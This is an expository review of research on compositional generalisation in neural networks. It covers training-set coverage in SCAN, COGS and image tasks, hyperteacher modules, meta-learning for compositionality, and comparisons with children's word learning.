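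Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" to SCAN, which has only three verbs besides "jump", and kept the grammar the same. They sampled training commands from the enlarged language and discarded every command containing "jump" except "jump" itself. They also dropped original examples so that the training set was never larger than the original 13,204. The test set stayed the same.

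Standard networks scored near zero when the training data had only three verbs besides the one being tested, but the accuracy of both the transformer and the LSTM rose to almost 100% as the number of verbs grew. A transformer trained on many verbs, with few commands for each, did well with only 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number. In another run, Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 100 ordinary verbs and ten that occurred only by themselves, and it got 94.5% right on commands that used those ten.

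The networks' word vectors suggest why this works. The more verbs the training data contained, the closer the vector for "jump" came to those of the other verbs. Lake and Baroni had found that their failing network did not group "jump" with similar verbs. A network trained on three verbs can learn each one's commands separately, but when there are a hundred, each occurring both alone and in longer commands, it is presumably easier to learn one rule for all of them. MLC extends this idea by changing the whole language from one training task to the next.

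Each new verb also has to appear in several longer commands. Patel and colleagues tried a training set in which 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten and the rest in one. The networks performed poorly with this set but handled milder imbalances.

In another experiment, they first trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 commands each and then continued training on the original SCAN data. The network did very badly on the test when they let all the weights change, but it was nearly perfect when they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the word vectors and the output layer. So a standard transformer can represent a solution to the original test, but ordinary training on the original data moves the network away from it.

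Coverage may also explain why transformers do better on the lexical part of COGS than on SCAN. The COGS training set includes three isolated words alongside 80 other verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names. Patel and colleagues removed some of these other words while keeping the training set at 2,500 examples, and accuracy on the isolated words fell as they removed more.

### Linking new words to old ones

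*From SCAN to Real Data* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds ten synonyms for each SCAN verb, such as "jump_0" for "jump", and gives the network a single training example of each synonym. A recurrent network then got 99.92% of the unseen commands with synonyms right. On real database questions, the same approach gave 45% to 69% accuracy for US geography and 36% to 45% for university courses, depending on the network.

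Patel and colleagues object that this is a different and easier problem. The input word "jump_0" is new, but its output JUMP occurs in thousands of longer answers during training. To test the effect of this, they changed the correct action for "jump" to WALK in both the training and test sets of the original "add jump" split. With no other change, a transformer became nearly perfect. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation of why "turn left" was so much easier than "jump", and it means that Shi and colleagues' SCAN result is mainly about learning synonyms. The "swim" and "clap" experiments don't have this weakness, because JUMP still occurs there only as the answer to "jump".

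### Pairs of attributes in images

Images make it possible to control coverage exactly. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) uses pictures with two attributes, such as a digit and its colour. If each attribute has n values, the possible pairs form an n × n grid. The training set pairs value i of the first attribute with values i to i+k−1 of the second, returning to the start after the last value, so each value has k partners. The network has to name both attributes and is tested on the n(n−k) pairs it has not seen.

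The network was a ResNet-50, a standard image model, trained from scratch. The checkpoint with the best test accuracy was used, so early stopping can't explain the failures. When trained on six of the nine pairs (n=3, k=2), the network was almost perfect on those pairs, but its accuracy on the other three dropped by 27–95%, and by about 78% for handwritten digits. In every dataset, accuracy on one attribute dropped by only 3–17%, probably because the network relied on the easier attribute and used it to guess the harder one.

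More images of the same pairs did not help. Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the training set with n=3 and k=1, and drops of 60% to 80% remained. That test is rather unfair, though, because with k=1 each digit always has the same colour. A network can label every training image correctly by colour alone, and adding more images of the same kind won't correct this. Their test on photographs of real objects is better evidence, because it used k=2 and more images still did not help.

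Uselis and colleagues found that making the training pairs more varied, by raising either n or k, improved accuracy on unseen pairs. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 images, the ResNet got 66.0% on unseen pairs after training on 40 pairs and 95.1% after training on 80. A vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, got 71.0% and 94.5%. Changing the architecture made little difference here compared with doubling the number of pairs. It mattered more on a harder set of invented shapes, where the ResNet got 80.1% and the transformer 66.0% after training on 13 of 14 partners per value. The transformer's accuracy fell to 57.3% when the number of images was doubled.

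### Why two partners per value can be enough

Suppose that there are ten digits and ten colours and that k=2. The training set has 20 pairs and the test has the other 80. Digit 0 appears in colours 0 and 1, digit 1 in colours 1 and 2, and so on, until digit 9 appears in colours 9 and 0. Now suppose that the network represents each image as the sum of one vector for the digit and one for the colour:

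f(i, j) = dᵢ + cⱼ.

The network has never seen digit 0 in colour 2. But it has seen three pairs from which that one follows:

f(0, 1) − f(1, 1) + f(1, 2) = (d₀ + c₁) − (d₁ + c₁) + (d₁ + c₂) = d₀ + c₂.

Reaching colour 3 takes two more steps, through digit 2. Because the 20 training pairs form a single loop, a chain like this reaches each of the 80 unseen pairs. With k=1 there are no chains, since no two training pairs share a digit or a colour.

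Uselis and colleagues prove that in this situation two partners per value are enough to build a classifier that makes no errors on unseen pairs. They assume the digit and colour vectors are independent enough that no mixture of colour vectors looks like a digit vector. They also describe the 20 equations as fixing all 20 vectors, which is not quite true, because adding the same vector to every digit vector and subtracting it from every colour vector leaves all the sums unchanged. The result still holds, because setting the average of each attribute's vectors to zero removes this shift.

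The proof assumes additive vectors, which the network has to learn. In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on fewer than about 10% of the pairs learned misleading features. Between 25% and 75%, both attributes could be read from the features, but the features were not cleanly additive. Strongly additive features appeared only above about 75%. So two partners per value are enough for a network whose representations are already additive, but a network trained from scratch needs far more.

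Large networks already trained on millions of images fall somewhere in between. Uselis and colleagues applied the two-partner method to the features of CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image models. In every dataset, the better model exceeded 90% on some attributes, but neither model exceeded 90% on all of them.

### Combining K of M modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied larger combinations with an artificial family of tasks called the hyperteacher. It has M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θₘ. A task picks up to K modules, gives each a strength zₘ between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up to make the weights of a small network:

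f_z(x) = Ω ReLU(Σₘ zₘ Θₘ x).

Here x is a list of 16 numbers, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. Each choice of modules gives a different function, and there are 906,192 ways to choose 6 of the 32 modules, not counting differences in their strengths.

The learner is a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network with no attention or built-in modules. It receives x and a code that specifies the task, and it must produce f_z(x). Redhardt and colleagues trained it on some of the tasks and measured its performance on the others with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a learner that always guesses the average.

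Performance on unseen tasks improved with a larger M or K, or with fewer held-out tasks, since each of these changes adds training tasks. The number of training tasks needed to reach an R² of 0.95 grew much more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better, provided they had enough training tasks. Larger networks did worse in Patel and colleagues' experiments, probably because SCAN's training set is small enough to memorise.

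A larger network can memorise more, so it was not obvious that size would help. Redhardt and colleagues explain it partly with a theorem: a multilayer perceptron can match any hyperteacher to within an error ε with a number of neurons proportional to 1/√ε + M. The proof builds the network by hand. The first layer computes the weights Σ zₘΘₘ, which is only a weighted sum and costs at most a number of neurons proportional to M. The next layers multiply these weights by x. A ReLU network can't multiply exactly, but it can use the identity

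ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

and approximate each square by short straight lines. With n lines the error is at most 1/(4n²), so the number of lines depends on ε and not on M. Storing each combination separately would take capacity that grows exponentially. As families get larger, the general solution therefore becomes far cheaper than the memorised one.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for this family, but not whether training will find them. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge this and point to other evidence that training tends to favour simple solutions.

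### Which combinations the training set needs

Every module must appear in training, or the network cannot learn it. Redhardt and colleagues call this condition compositional support. The modules must also be linked, so that no group of them appears only with members of its own group. This second condition is called connected support.

For example, suppose the teacher has one hidden unit, to which module A contributes 2 and module B contributes −1. If a task uses both, the unit adds them and then applies ReLU, which gives 1. A different teacher might have one hidden unit for A and another for B, and add the results after ReLU, which gives 2 + 0 = 2. If A and B never appear together in training, the two teachers produce the same training data, and no learner could tell which one to copy. Models trained on the digits and colours with k=1 fail for the same reason.

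Redhardt and colleagues tested this with M=16 and K=3. Performance on unseen tasks fell when they left out one module or split the modules into two groups that never mix. It also fell when a few modules were rare, presumably because the network can memorise the one or two tasks in which a rare module appears, but having a few very common modules did no harm. Patel and colleagues found much the same with their unevenly distributed verbs.

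The form of the task code mattered less. Redhardt and colleagues tried six codes, including a written instruction, a scrambled code and a set of worked examples of the task. Networks reached an R² of at least 0.95 on unseen tasks with all six, although some codes required a larger network.

They also found that the task's parts can be recovered from the hidden layers of successful networks by taking weighted sums of the activity, a method called linear decoding. Decoding from the third hidden layer gave an R² of 0.90 to 0.99 across the six codes. When the code was a set of worked examples, linear decoding failed completely on the input itself, so the network had worked out the parts and represented them in a linearly decodable form. Networks that generalised badly also scored badly on linear decoding, even when the input listed the parts explicitly. This correlation doesn't show that the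 form of the representation causes the generalisation.

### Two titles that seem to disagree

Redhardt and colleagues find that scaling can lead to compositional generalisation, while Uselis and colleagues find that it mostly does not. They mean different things by scaling data. In Redhardt and colleagues' hyperteacher experiments, inputs x are unlimited and more data means more distinct tasks. In Uselis and colleagues' image experiments, more data means more pictures of the same pairs. Both groups found that coverage matters more than volume. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found the same for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Training on many combinations of attributes with few images each gave better results than training on few combinations with many images each.

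The two groups differ more on how much coverage is enough. Uselis and colleagues needed most of the pairs for good results, whereas a small share of the tasks was enough in large hyperteacher families. One possible reason is that most of the image grids had only 6 to 14 values per attribute, so even a large share of the pairs gave each value few partners. Another is that the hyperteacher's learner has a code that specifies the parts, while an image network must first learn to separate digit from colour.

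How much coverage a network needs also depends on its architecture. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, transformers needed fewer distinct tasks than multilayer perceptrons. Advocates of networks with built-in modules hope these will need even fewer.

### Agents that move around

In all these experiments the researcher picks every example, whereas an agent that acts in an environment gets much of its training data from its own movements. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent with a standard design to follow instructions in a simulated 3D room. It learned to find all the objects in a set but to lift only some of them, and could then lift the others on command almost perfectly.

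Negation was much harder. The agent learned to follow instructions such as "find a not box" in a room with a box and one other object. It was trained with some words and then tested with others. After training with six words, it got 40% right, which is below the 50% expected by chance, so it went to the object it was supposed to avoid more often than not. With 40 words it got 60% right, and with 100 words 78%.

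The environment also mattered. Hill and colleagues set the same task, putting an object on a bed, in the 3D room and in a flat grid seen from above. On unseen combinations, the agent scored 63% in the room and 40% in the grid. When they gave the grid agent a smaller view centred on itself, with the same instructions, its score rose to 60%.

Hill and colleagues also compared an agent that moves with a classifier that looks at one still image, using the same network except for its last layer. On new pairs of colour and shape, the agent got 100% and the classifier 80%. Hill and colleagues credit the richer views that come from moving around, but the agent also learned from rewards while the classifier learned from labelled answers. The result seems to conflict with Uselis and colleagues' finding that more images of the same pairs don't help. Extra views may help only when the training pairs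 already overlap enough, and each of Hill and colleagues' colours had appeared with several shapes.

### Does wider coverage just make the test easier?

One objection is that each combination added to the training set leaves one fewer on which the network can fail, so a network trained on 80 of 100 pairs has only 20 left to generalise to. In the image experiments, every digit and colour has also appeared in its usual role during training, so they test at most weak systematicity on Hadley's scale. The objection doesn't apply to Patel and colleagues' SCAN result, because the test set stayed the same and "jump" never appeared in a longer command during training.

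The best reply to the objection is that the number of combinations needed grows more slowly than the number possible. With additive vectors, 2n pairs out of n² are enough, which is 20% of the pairs for n=10 but only 2% for n=100. Redhardt and colleagues include this idea in their definition of compositional generalisation, which requires the number of training tasks to grow less than exponentially with K. Without this requirement, a network that had seen nearly every task would qualify.

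For a more practical example, *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes robot tasks that combine several instructions in sequence, with 64 possible sequences. Small training sets in which every instruction appeared at least once gave poor results on new sequences. Training on 16 sequences, chosen to include the necessary pairs of instructions, gave 78.2% success on new ones, while training on all 64 gave 78.6% overall. If each sequence has three steps with four options each, 16 sequences are just enough to include every pair of options from different steps once. With five steps there would be 1,024 possible sequences, but 16 could still cover every pair.

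In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) raise a subtler form of the objection, that a new sequence of steps can compute a function that is not new. They used string operations such as "keep the vowels", "find the most common letter" and "sort". If the most common letter of a string is a vowel, several orders of these operations give the same answer, so a network that has learned one order may get another right without combining the operations.

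Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on some sequences of operations and tested them on others. Transformers that had to give the final answer directly appeared to generalise when test sequences computed the same functions as training sequences, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed this overlap. The researchers used a strict standard for overlap, counting two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on only 1% of inputs. But these transformers also generalised poorly on a second set of operations, random one-to-one substitutions of letters, which had no overlap. Transformers also did worse the more the positions and neighbours of each operation differed between training and test, even if they had learned to write out intermediate results.

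This seems to contradict Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks did learn entirely new functions, but the difference is probably due to how the parts combine. The hyperteacher adds its modules together in a single step. In Pruthi and colleagues' tasks, each operation works on the result of the one before, so a network that answers directly has to carry out the whole chain internally. Good coverage seems to be enough for adding modules but not for chaining operations.

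Wider coverage also helps much less with values or structures outside the training range. Sethi and colleagues trained their diffusion models to draw two to seven circles, and the models reached only 52.5% when asked for zero, one, eight or nine. Results also varied with the random seed. Of ten models that differed only in their seed and were trained to draw arrows at angles between 45° and 315°, four drew the missing angles with an average error below 2° and three were off by more than 30°. In program writing, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports that a diverse training set gave a model the most stable success rate, about 19% on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of program. Performance was still worse on programs with new structures, and more computing power did not easily remove the difference.

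Deliberately widening coverage also requires knowing what the parts are. Redhardt and colleagues could list their modules because they had made them, and they consider how to choose training data for real problems an open question. Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairs were missing from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Plausible descriptions such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occur rarely or never. A larger collection of the same kind would mostly add more pictures of pairs that are already common.

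## Can a standard network learn to generalise systematically through practice?

In most of the experiments on coverage, each word kept the same meaning throughout training. In meta-learning, the network trains on a long series of small tasks, called episodes, and has to work out each one from a few examples. A word's meaning can change from one episode to the next, so memorising meanings is useless. The network does well only if it learns to pick up a new meaning and immediately combine it with other words. Conventional training on SCAN gives no practice at this.

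### Two early versions

*Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) tested the idea on SCAN with an LSTM that used attention to look up study examples in an external memory. Lake shuffled the meanings of the four verbs in every training episode, so that "jump" might mean WALK and "look" might mean JUMP. At test, the memory held only the four verbs with their original meanings. The network got 99.95% of the "add jump" commands right, while the same LSTM without the memory got 0.03% after conventional training.

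In this first experiment, the network had practised some of the test answers. There are 24 ways to assign four meanings to four verbs, and Lake left only the original one out of training. In five of the other 23, "jump" still means JUMP. Lake then ran a stricter experiment with 20 invented verbs and 20 invented actions, in which "jump" never meant JUMP during training. Accuracy was still 98.71%. A conventional LSTM trained on the same enlarged vocabulary got 12.26%, so the extra verbs explain only a small part of the gain. But only the meta-trained network had the memory, so Lake had changed the architecture as well as the training.

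Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, kept ordinary networks and a single fixed language, and changed the objective. Each training step uses two batches of sentences. The second batch resembles the first, with many of the same words in other arrangements. The method makes a trial update of the weights θ on the first batch,

θ′ = θ − α∇L₁(θ),

where L₁ is the loss on that batch and α is the size of the step. It then makes the real update, which reduces L₁(θ) + L₂(θ′). The second term is the loss on the second batch after the trial update. If the trial update only memorised whole phrases from the first batch, it does little for the second, and the term stays high.

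On COGS, training with a two-step objective on paired batches of similar sentences raised a transformer's accuracy on new combinations from 58.6% to 66.7% and an LSTM's from 34.5% to 41.0%. The transformer already reached 64.4% when the batches were paired at random, so most of its gain came from the two-step objective and not from the choice of similar sentences. On the maximum compound divergence splits of SCAN, the transformer stayed below 7%. Csordás and colleagues reached 80% on COGS using only better ordinary settings, so this form of practice is rather weak.

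### How MLC works

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to changing meanings and replaced the special memory with a standard transformer. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). For their main experiment, one training episode works as follows:

1. A program draws a grammar at random. Four rules each give an invented word one coloured circle as its meaning. Three more rules define function words, which rearrange or repeat the meanings of the words around them. A last rule, the same in every episode, joins the remaining pieces from left to right.
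2. The program uses the grammar to make 14 study examples, each with its answer, and ten queries. No input or output is longer than eight symbols.
3. The encoder receives a query and all 14 study examples as one long string. The grammar itself stays hidden.
4. The decoder writes an answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable.
5. The next episode has a different grammar.

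The network's weights stay fixed at test time, so it can learn about the new language only from the study examples in its input. This makes MLC a form of training for in-context learning.

The network must also reproduce the answers to the study examples during training. Because these answers are in its input, the exercise teaches it to look them up there. When Lake left out the same exercise in the first SCAN experiment of 2019, accuracy on "add jump" fell from 99.95% to 5.43%.

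The transformer is small, with three encoder layers, three decoder layers and about 1.4 million weights. It trained for 50 passes through 100,000 episodes. Lake and Baroni kept the weights that had the lowest loss on 200 validation grammars, none of which occurred in training. Choosing weights by validation loss had misled earlier researchers because their validation data contained nothing new.

### An episode worked by hand

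In the episode that Lake and Baroni used to compare the network with people, "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "lug" means BLUE. There are three function words:

- "fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED.
- "blicket" puts the word after it between two copies of the word before it, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "kiki" swaps whatever is on its two sides, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

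In the notation of rewrite rules, with u for a single word and x for a string of any length, these are

u fep → u u u
u₁ blicket u₂ → u₁ u₂ u₁
x₁ kiki x₂ → x₂ x₁.

In the query "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the word "kiki" has "wif blicket dax" on its left and "lug" on its right, so the answer starts with the meaning of "lug" and ends with the meaning of "wif blicket dax". "Lug" means BLUE, and "wif blicket dax" means GREEN RED GREEN by the rule for "blicket". The whole answer is therefore BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

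A learner could also have applied "kiki" first, to "dax" and "lug" only, which gives BLUE RED. Putting that between two GREENs gives GREEN BLUE RED GREEN. The examples with one function word each don't show which order is right, so Lake and Baroni included study examples that combine functions, in which "kiki" applies last.

### People and the network on the same test

Lake and Baroni gave this language to 25 people recruited online. They learned each function word from two examples and then studied combinations. The study examples stayed on the screen during the test, so participants did not have to memorise them. They gave exactly the right answer to 80.7% of the queries, and to 72.5% of those whose answers were longer than any in the study examples.

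People's mistakes followed patterns. In 24.4% of the errors, they gave one circle per word, as though "fep" were the name of a colour. In 23.3% of the errors involving "kiki", they put the circles in the same order as the words, for example answering RED BLUE to "dax kiki lug".

The most systematic of ten MLC runs got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni sampled its answers in proportion to their probability, it was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time on the longer answers. In 56.3% of its errors, the network gave one circle per word, more than twice the human share, and 13.8% of its errors with "kiki" kept the word order.

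Lake and Baroni built the closeness of 82.4% to 80.7% into the training, so it is less impressive than it looks. They replaced the right answer with a typical human mistake in 20% of the training queries, a percentage they picked to match the human error rate. The experiment still shows that one set of weights can encode both the rules and a human-like tendency to break them.

They also scored models by how probable they made the actual human answers, using log-likelihood, where closer to zero is better. MLC scored −358.1, and the same transformer scored −496.9 when trained only on correct answers. A hand-written symbolic program that knew the grammar and made the same kinds of mistakes did as well as MLC, scoring −357.2. So on this task, a network fits the human answers no better than explicit rules do. MLC was well ahead in a second task, where 29 other people guessed the meanings of invented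 phrases without any examples, but for that task it had trained on the answers of other participants.

Two controls used the same architecture without MLC's practice. One, a conventional transformer trained only on the 14 study examples, got 0% in all ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni chose its stopping point by its loss on the test queries. This is a harsh comparison, because 14 examples are very few for a network that starts from random weights, while the human participants had spoken a language all their lives. The other, more informative control trained on study examples from the same grammars as MLC, but each of its queries repeated one of the study examples. It scored −1,586.4, not much better than the −1,926.5 of random guessing. Seeing thousands of grammars was therefore not enough, and the network had to practise answering new queries.

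### The same transformer on SCAN and COGS

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni shuffled the words in the existing training sets instead of inventing new grammars. In SCAN, each episode has ten study examples and two queries, one of which repeats a study example. In 95% of the episodes, one random shuffle reassigns the input words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", and another reassigns the six corresponding actions. For example, "walk twice" with the answer WALK WALK might become "jump twice" with the answer RUN RUN. The words "twice", "thrice", "around", "opposite", "and" and "after" keep their meanings. At test time, all the words have their original meanings, and the study examples are drawn at random from the training set. For the "add jump" split only, they always include the example that maps "jump" to JUMP.

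The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers for the same transformer with conventional training and with MLC, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Conventional training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, ordinary items | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, "add jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, ordinary items | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| COGS, lexical generalisation | 6.08 | 0.87 |

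"Around right" and "opposite right" are SCAN splits that leave those two-word combinations out of training. On COGS, conventional training already does well, as Wu and colleagues also found, so MLC has little room to improve on it. On "add jump", the difference between MLC and conventional training is about as large as it could be. The network has nearly the same number of weights in both cases, but its training data and input differ. This comparison refutes the claim that a transformer of this kind has no suitable weights for the task, and the weaker claim that training can't find them.

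The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of training. The study examples in SCAN and COGS are long, and attention over one string of about 1,500 symbols takes too much computation. Lake and Baroni therefore paired the query with each study example separately, encoded the pairs one at a time and added a vector to mark which example each piece came from. These components are standard, but their arrangement is part of the design, not the training. It seems unlikely to explain a 99-point difference.

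A more serious question is what the test still requires. On Hadley's scale, "add jump" originally required strong systematicity, because "jump" had never occurred in a longer command. After the shuffling, it has occurred in every position that the other shuffled words occupy, but with changing meanings. Two random shuffles of six items even give "jump" the meaning JUMP in about one episode in six. This leak can't be the main explanation, since Lake's stricter experiment in 2019 excluded it and still reached 98.71%. But practice had made the word's position familiar, and the network only had to find out what the word meant this time.

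The method also requires knowing which words to shuffle. For COGS, Lake and Baroni grouped the vocabulary into common nouns (406), proper names (103) and two classes of verb, and shuffled words within each group. They argue that a learner could discover such classes from the contexts in which words occur, and they did not give the network the pairing between English words and logical symbols. Still, the groupings supply knowledge about the language that conventional training doesn't.

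The benefit isn't limited to transformers. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM with a memory by this method. On queries from the 200 validation grammars, the transformer got 95.2% right and the LSTM 87.8%. However, they attribute such success to recombining practised forms, not to learning rules.

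Lake and Baroni present MLC as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It answers the common reading of their 1988 argument, that a network can't behave systematically without symbolic machinery. It is a weaker answer to their original demand for a mechanism that guarantees systematic minds, because the perfect score came from the best of ten runs and the ability depended on episodes that Lake and Baroni designed for the purpose.

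### Longer outputs and new structures

MLC got every item wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural kinds of generalisation in COGS. The likely reason is that shuffling words never makes a command longer or nests a clause more deeply, so the network got no practice at either.

In the invented languages, MLC did handle answers longer than those in the study examples, but there the training episodes had included such queries. Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC works when the new episode as a whole resembles the training episodes, even if the query is unlike its study examples. They suggest that the right episodes could also teach networks to handle longer and more complex sentences.

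Lake had already tried something like this in 2019, training a network to go from short to long sequences. In each training episode, the study commands required fewer than 12 actions and the queries required 12 to 22. On test queries that required 24 or more, accuracy was 16.64%, compared with 7.71% for a conventional LSTM, so practice at extending one range of lengths hardly helped with the next. The decoder was an LSTM, which Newman and colleagues found tends to end its outputs too early, so a different decoder might have done better. But the result makes it doubtful that practice alone solves the length problem.

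### The problem of incentive and practice

Irie and Lake (2024) generalise from such experiments in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, a review published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2025. They argue that networks have failed several famous tests because their training objective never included the ability in question, which left them with no incentive to acquire it and no opportunity to practise it. They call this the problem of incentive and practice.

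Their clearest example is forgetting. A network that learns to classify animals and then handwritten characters usually loses the first skill. During the second task, the loss depends only on the characters, so forgetting the animals does not increase it. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding penalties that protect old weights. Irie and Lake regard such penalties as indirect substitutes for the actual goal of good performance on both tasks at the end.

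Meta-learning puts that goal into the objective. An episode has a sequence of demonstrations S, some queries X and the desired answers Y, and training looks for the weights θ that maximise

p_θ(Y | S, X)

over many episodes. For forgetting, S contains examples of the first task followed by examples of the second, and X contains images from both. A network that forgets the first task now gets a worse score. Irie and colleagues tried this with a variant of the transformer whose memory has a fixed size, so that it couldn't simply keep every example. It learned the tasks of a standard benchmark in sequence without the usual collapse, where hand-designed methods had failed. For systematic generalisation, the demonstrations are the study examples of MLC, and the queries are new combinations.

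The claim implies that neural networks fail at systematic generalisation mainly because of how they are trained. Irie and Lake stress that these successes required no change to the basic architectures now in use.

The evidence that practice helps is strong where practice is the only thing that changes, as in "add jump". But Patel and colleagues' transformer learned to use isolated verbs after conventional training on a language with many verbs, without any explicit incentive to form new combinations. Lake's network had such an incentive and still failed on longer commands. One could reply that a wide vocabulary is a kind of practice and that Lake's network had the wrong kind. That would make the claim that success depends on practice hard to refute, because one could blame any failure on a lack of the right practice.

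Irie and Lake acknowledge three limits. A researcher has to be able to express the skill as demonstrations, queries and answers. The network will probably fail on problems very different from those it practised, just as a conventional network fails outside its training data. Somebody usually has to design the episodes by hand.

The training of large language models may be an exception to the last of these. These models learn to predict the next word, and ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new phrases a few lines later. Predicting those later words gives the model an incentive to learn the term quickly and combine it with others. Irie and Lake think this helps to explain why language models do better on the classic tests than earlier networks did. However, Lake and Baroni's preliminary experiments suggested that GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, still struggled with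 their invented languages. Textbooks and worked solutions give similar practice at reasoning in steps. But text gives little practice with rare combinations, and Irie and Lake expect that some skills will need extra MLC-style episodes.

### Practice with pictures

All the MLC experiments so far used strings of words. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method also works on pictures of coloured shapes on a ten-by-ten grid. In each episode, three features of an object determine what happens to it. For example, its shape might make it turn clockwise, its colour might make it move one cell to the right, and a certain neighbouring object might make it grow to the left. An object with two or three of these features undergoes all the corresponding changes.

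The network sees 12 study examples, six with one change and six with two. It then has to produce the result for an object with all three features. The features' meanings differ between episodes, as word meanings do in MLC. Mondorf and colleagues also held back some triples of changes from training. A network might train on moving, turning and mirroring together, and see moving, turning and growing together only in the test.

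The transformer had 5.7 million weights and trained on about 83,000 episodes. Across four ways of dividing the triples between training and test, it drew 86.73% of the test grids exactly right. When Mondorf and colleagues allowed more colours and more directions of movement and growth, it scored 88.10%, so the result doesn't depend on having very few possible changes.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The figures below are averages over the same four divisions.

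| What the network had | Test grids exactly right (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 86.73 |
| No practice at copying the study answers | 69.05 |
| No study examples with a single change | 75.27 |
| No study examples with two changes | 21.01 |

Without the single changes, the network lost only about 11 points, so it could usually work out the parts from the pairs. Without the pairs, it lost more than 65 points. A learner with a general ability to combine changes should be able to go from one to three, but this network mostly couldn't. It seems to have learned instead to extend a combination by one more part.

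Part of this drop may also be because the network didn't know the order in which to apply the changes. Growing to the left and then turning clockwise gives a different shape from turning first, and the network could infer the order from pairs but not from single changes. This explanation would fail if the order was the same in every episode, because the network could then have learned it during training. The results without pairs also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 19 points across the four divisions, so the network could do much better with some triples than with others.

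Mondorf and colleagues' comparison with a much larger model also supports the importance of practice. They tested a language model with eight billion weights that other researchers had adapted to this type of grid puzzle. It solved 0.70% of the test items from the first of the four divisions. After brief further training on the study examples of the test episodes, it solved 78.20%, about the same as the small MLC network (78.26%). The large model's architecture was therefore already adequate for most of these puzzles. But the extra training was a different and more generous kind of help than MLC gives, because MLC's weights stay fixed during testing.

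### Do children get comparable practice?

If practice explains how networks become systematic, it might also explain how people do. Lake and Baroni say their procedure is not a realistic account of childhood, since no child works through 100,000 invented grammars. They defend a looser version, in which children hear new words all the time, need to use them at once in new sentences, and improve at this with experience. If this is right, the ability should grow with age, and a child's ordinary surroundings should provide enough practice.

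There is some evidence that children's ability to combine functions or patterns grows with age, though the age at which they succeed depends on the task. In *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, Piantadosi and Aslin (2016) taught two new functions to children between three and a half and four and a half. Without any training on the combination, the children predicted the result of applying one function after the other better than chance. *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings* reports that when children in kindergarten and first grade continued curves that combine two patterns, such as a wave whose height keeps increasing, nearly half included the combination in their drawings. In an earlier and harder task, which required children to remember several transformations of a picture, only those aged about seven and a half or more succeeded.

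These results can't separate practice from maturation. Older children have had more experience, but their memory and attention are also more developed. Early successes without training on the combination don't show that the ability is inborn either, because a four-year-old has already had years of practice with language.

It is easier to test whether a child's surroundings contain suitable material. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made practice episodes from real speech to children. They took sentences that shared an uncommon word and replaced it with a blank marker, which was the same in every episode. The network had to learn from the first sentences how the hidden word behaves and predict the next sentence that used it. The training text had 5.8 million words and punctuation marks, roughly what a child hears in a year.

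Wang and colleagues then tested the network on words it had never learned. It saw four example sentences for each of four unknown words, then had to choose which word filled the blank in a new sentence. It chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama-3 8B, a language model trained on vastly more text, scored 71%. On a more varied collection that also included children's books and Wikipedia articles, the network scored 77% and Llama-3 8B scored 78%.

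So the speech that children hear contains usable material for this kind of practice. But Wang and colleagues had to collect the sentences for each word, put them next to each other and mark the word to learn, and nobody does this for a child. The test also measured whether the network could recognise a suitable word, which is easier than carrying out "skip twice". Irie and Lake wrote that they knew of no successful meta-learning model whose episodes matched human development in surroundings, statistics and amount of data.

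In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) analysed vocabulary records for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had reported which words their child could say at several ages. Frank fitted a model in which a child's ability grows in proportion to κ log t, where t is age. If κ is 1, each hour of hearing language contributes equally, and if κ is larger, later hours contribute more. The estimates for the children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

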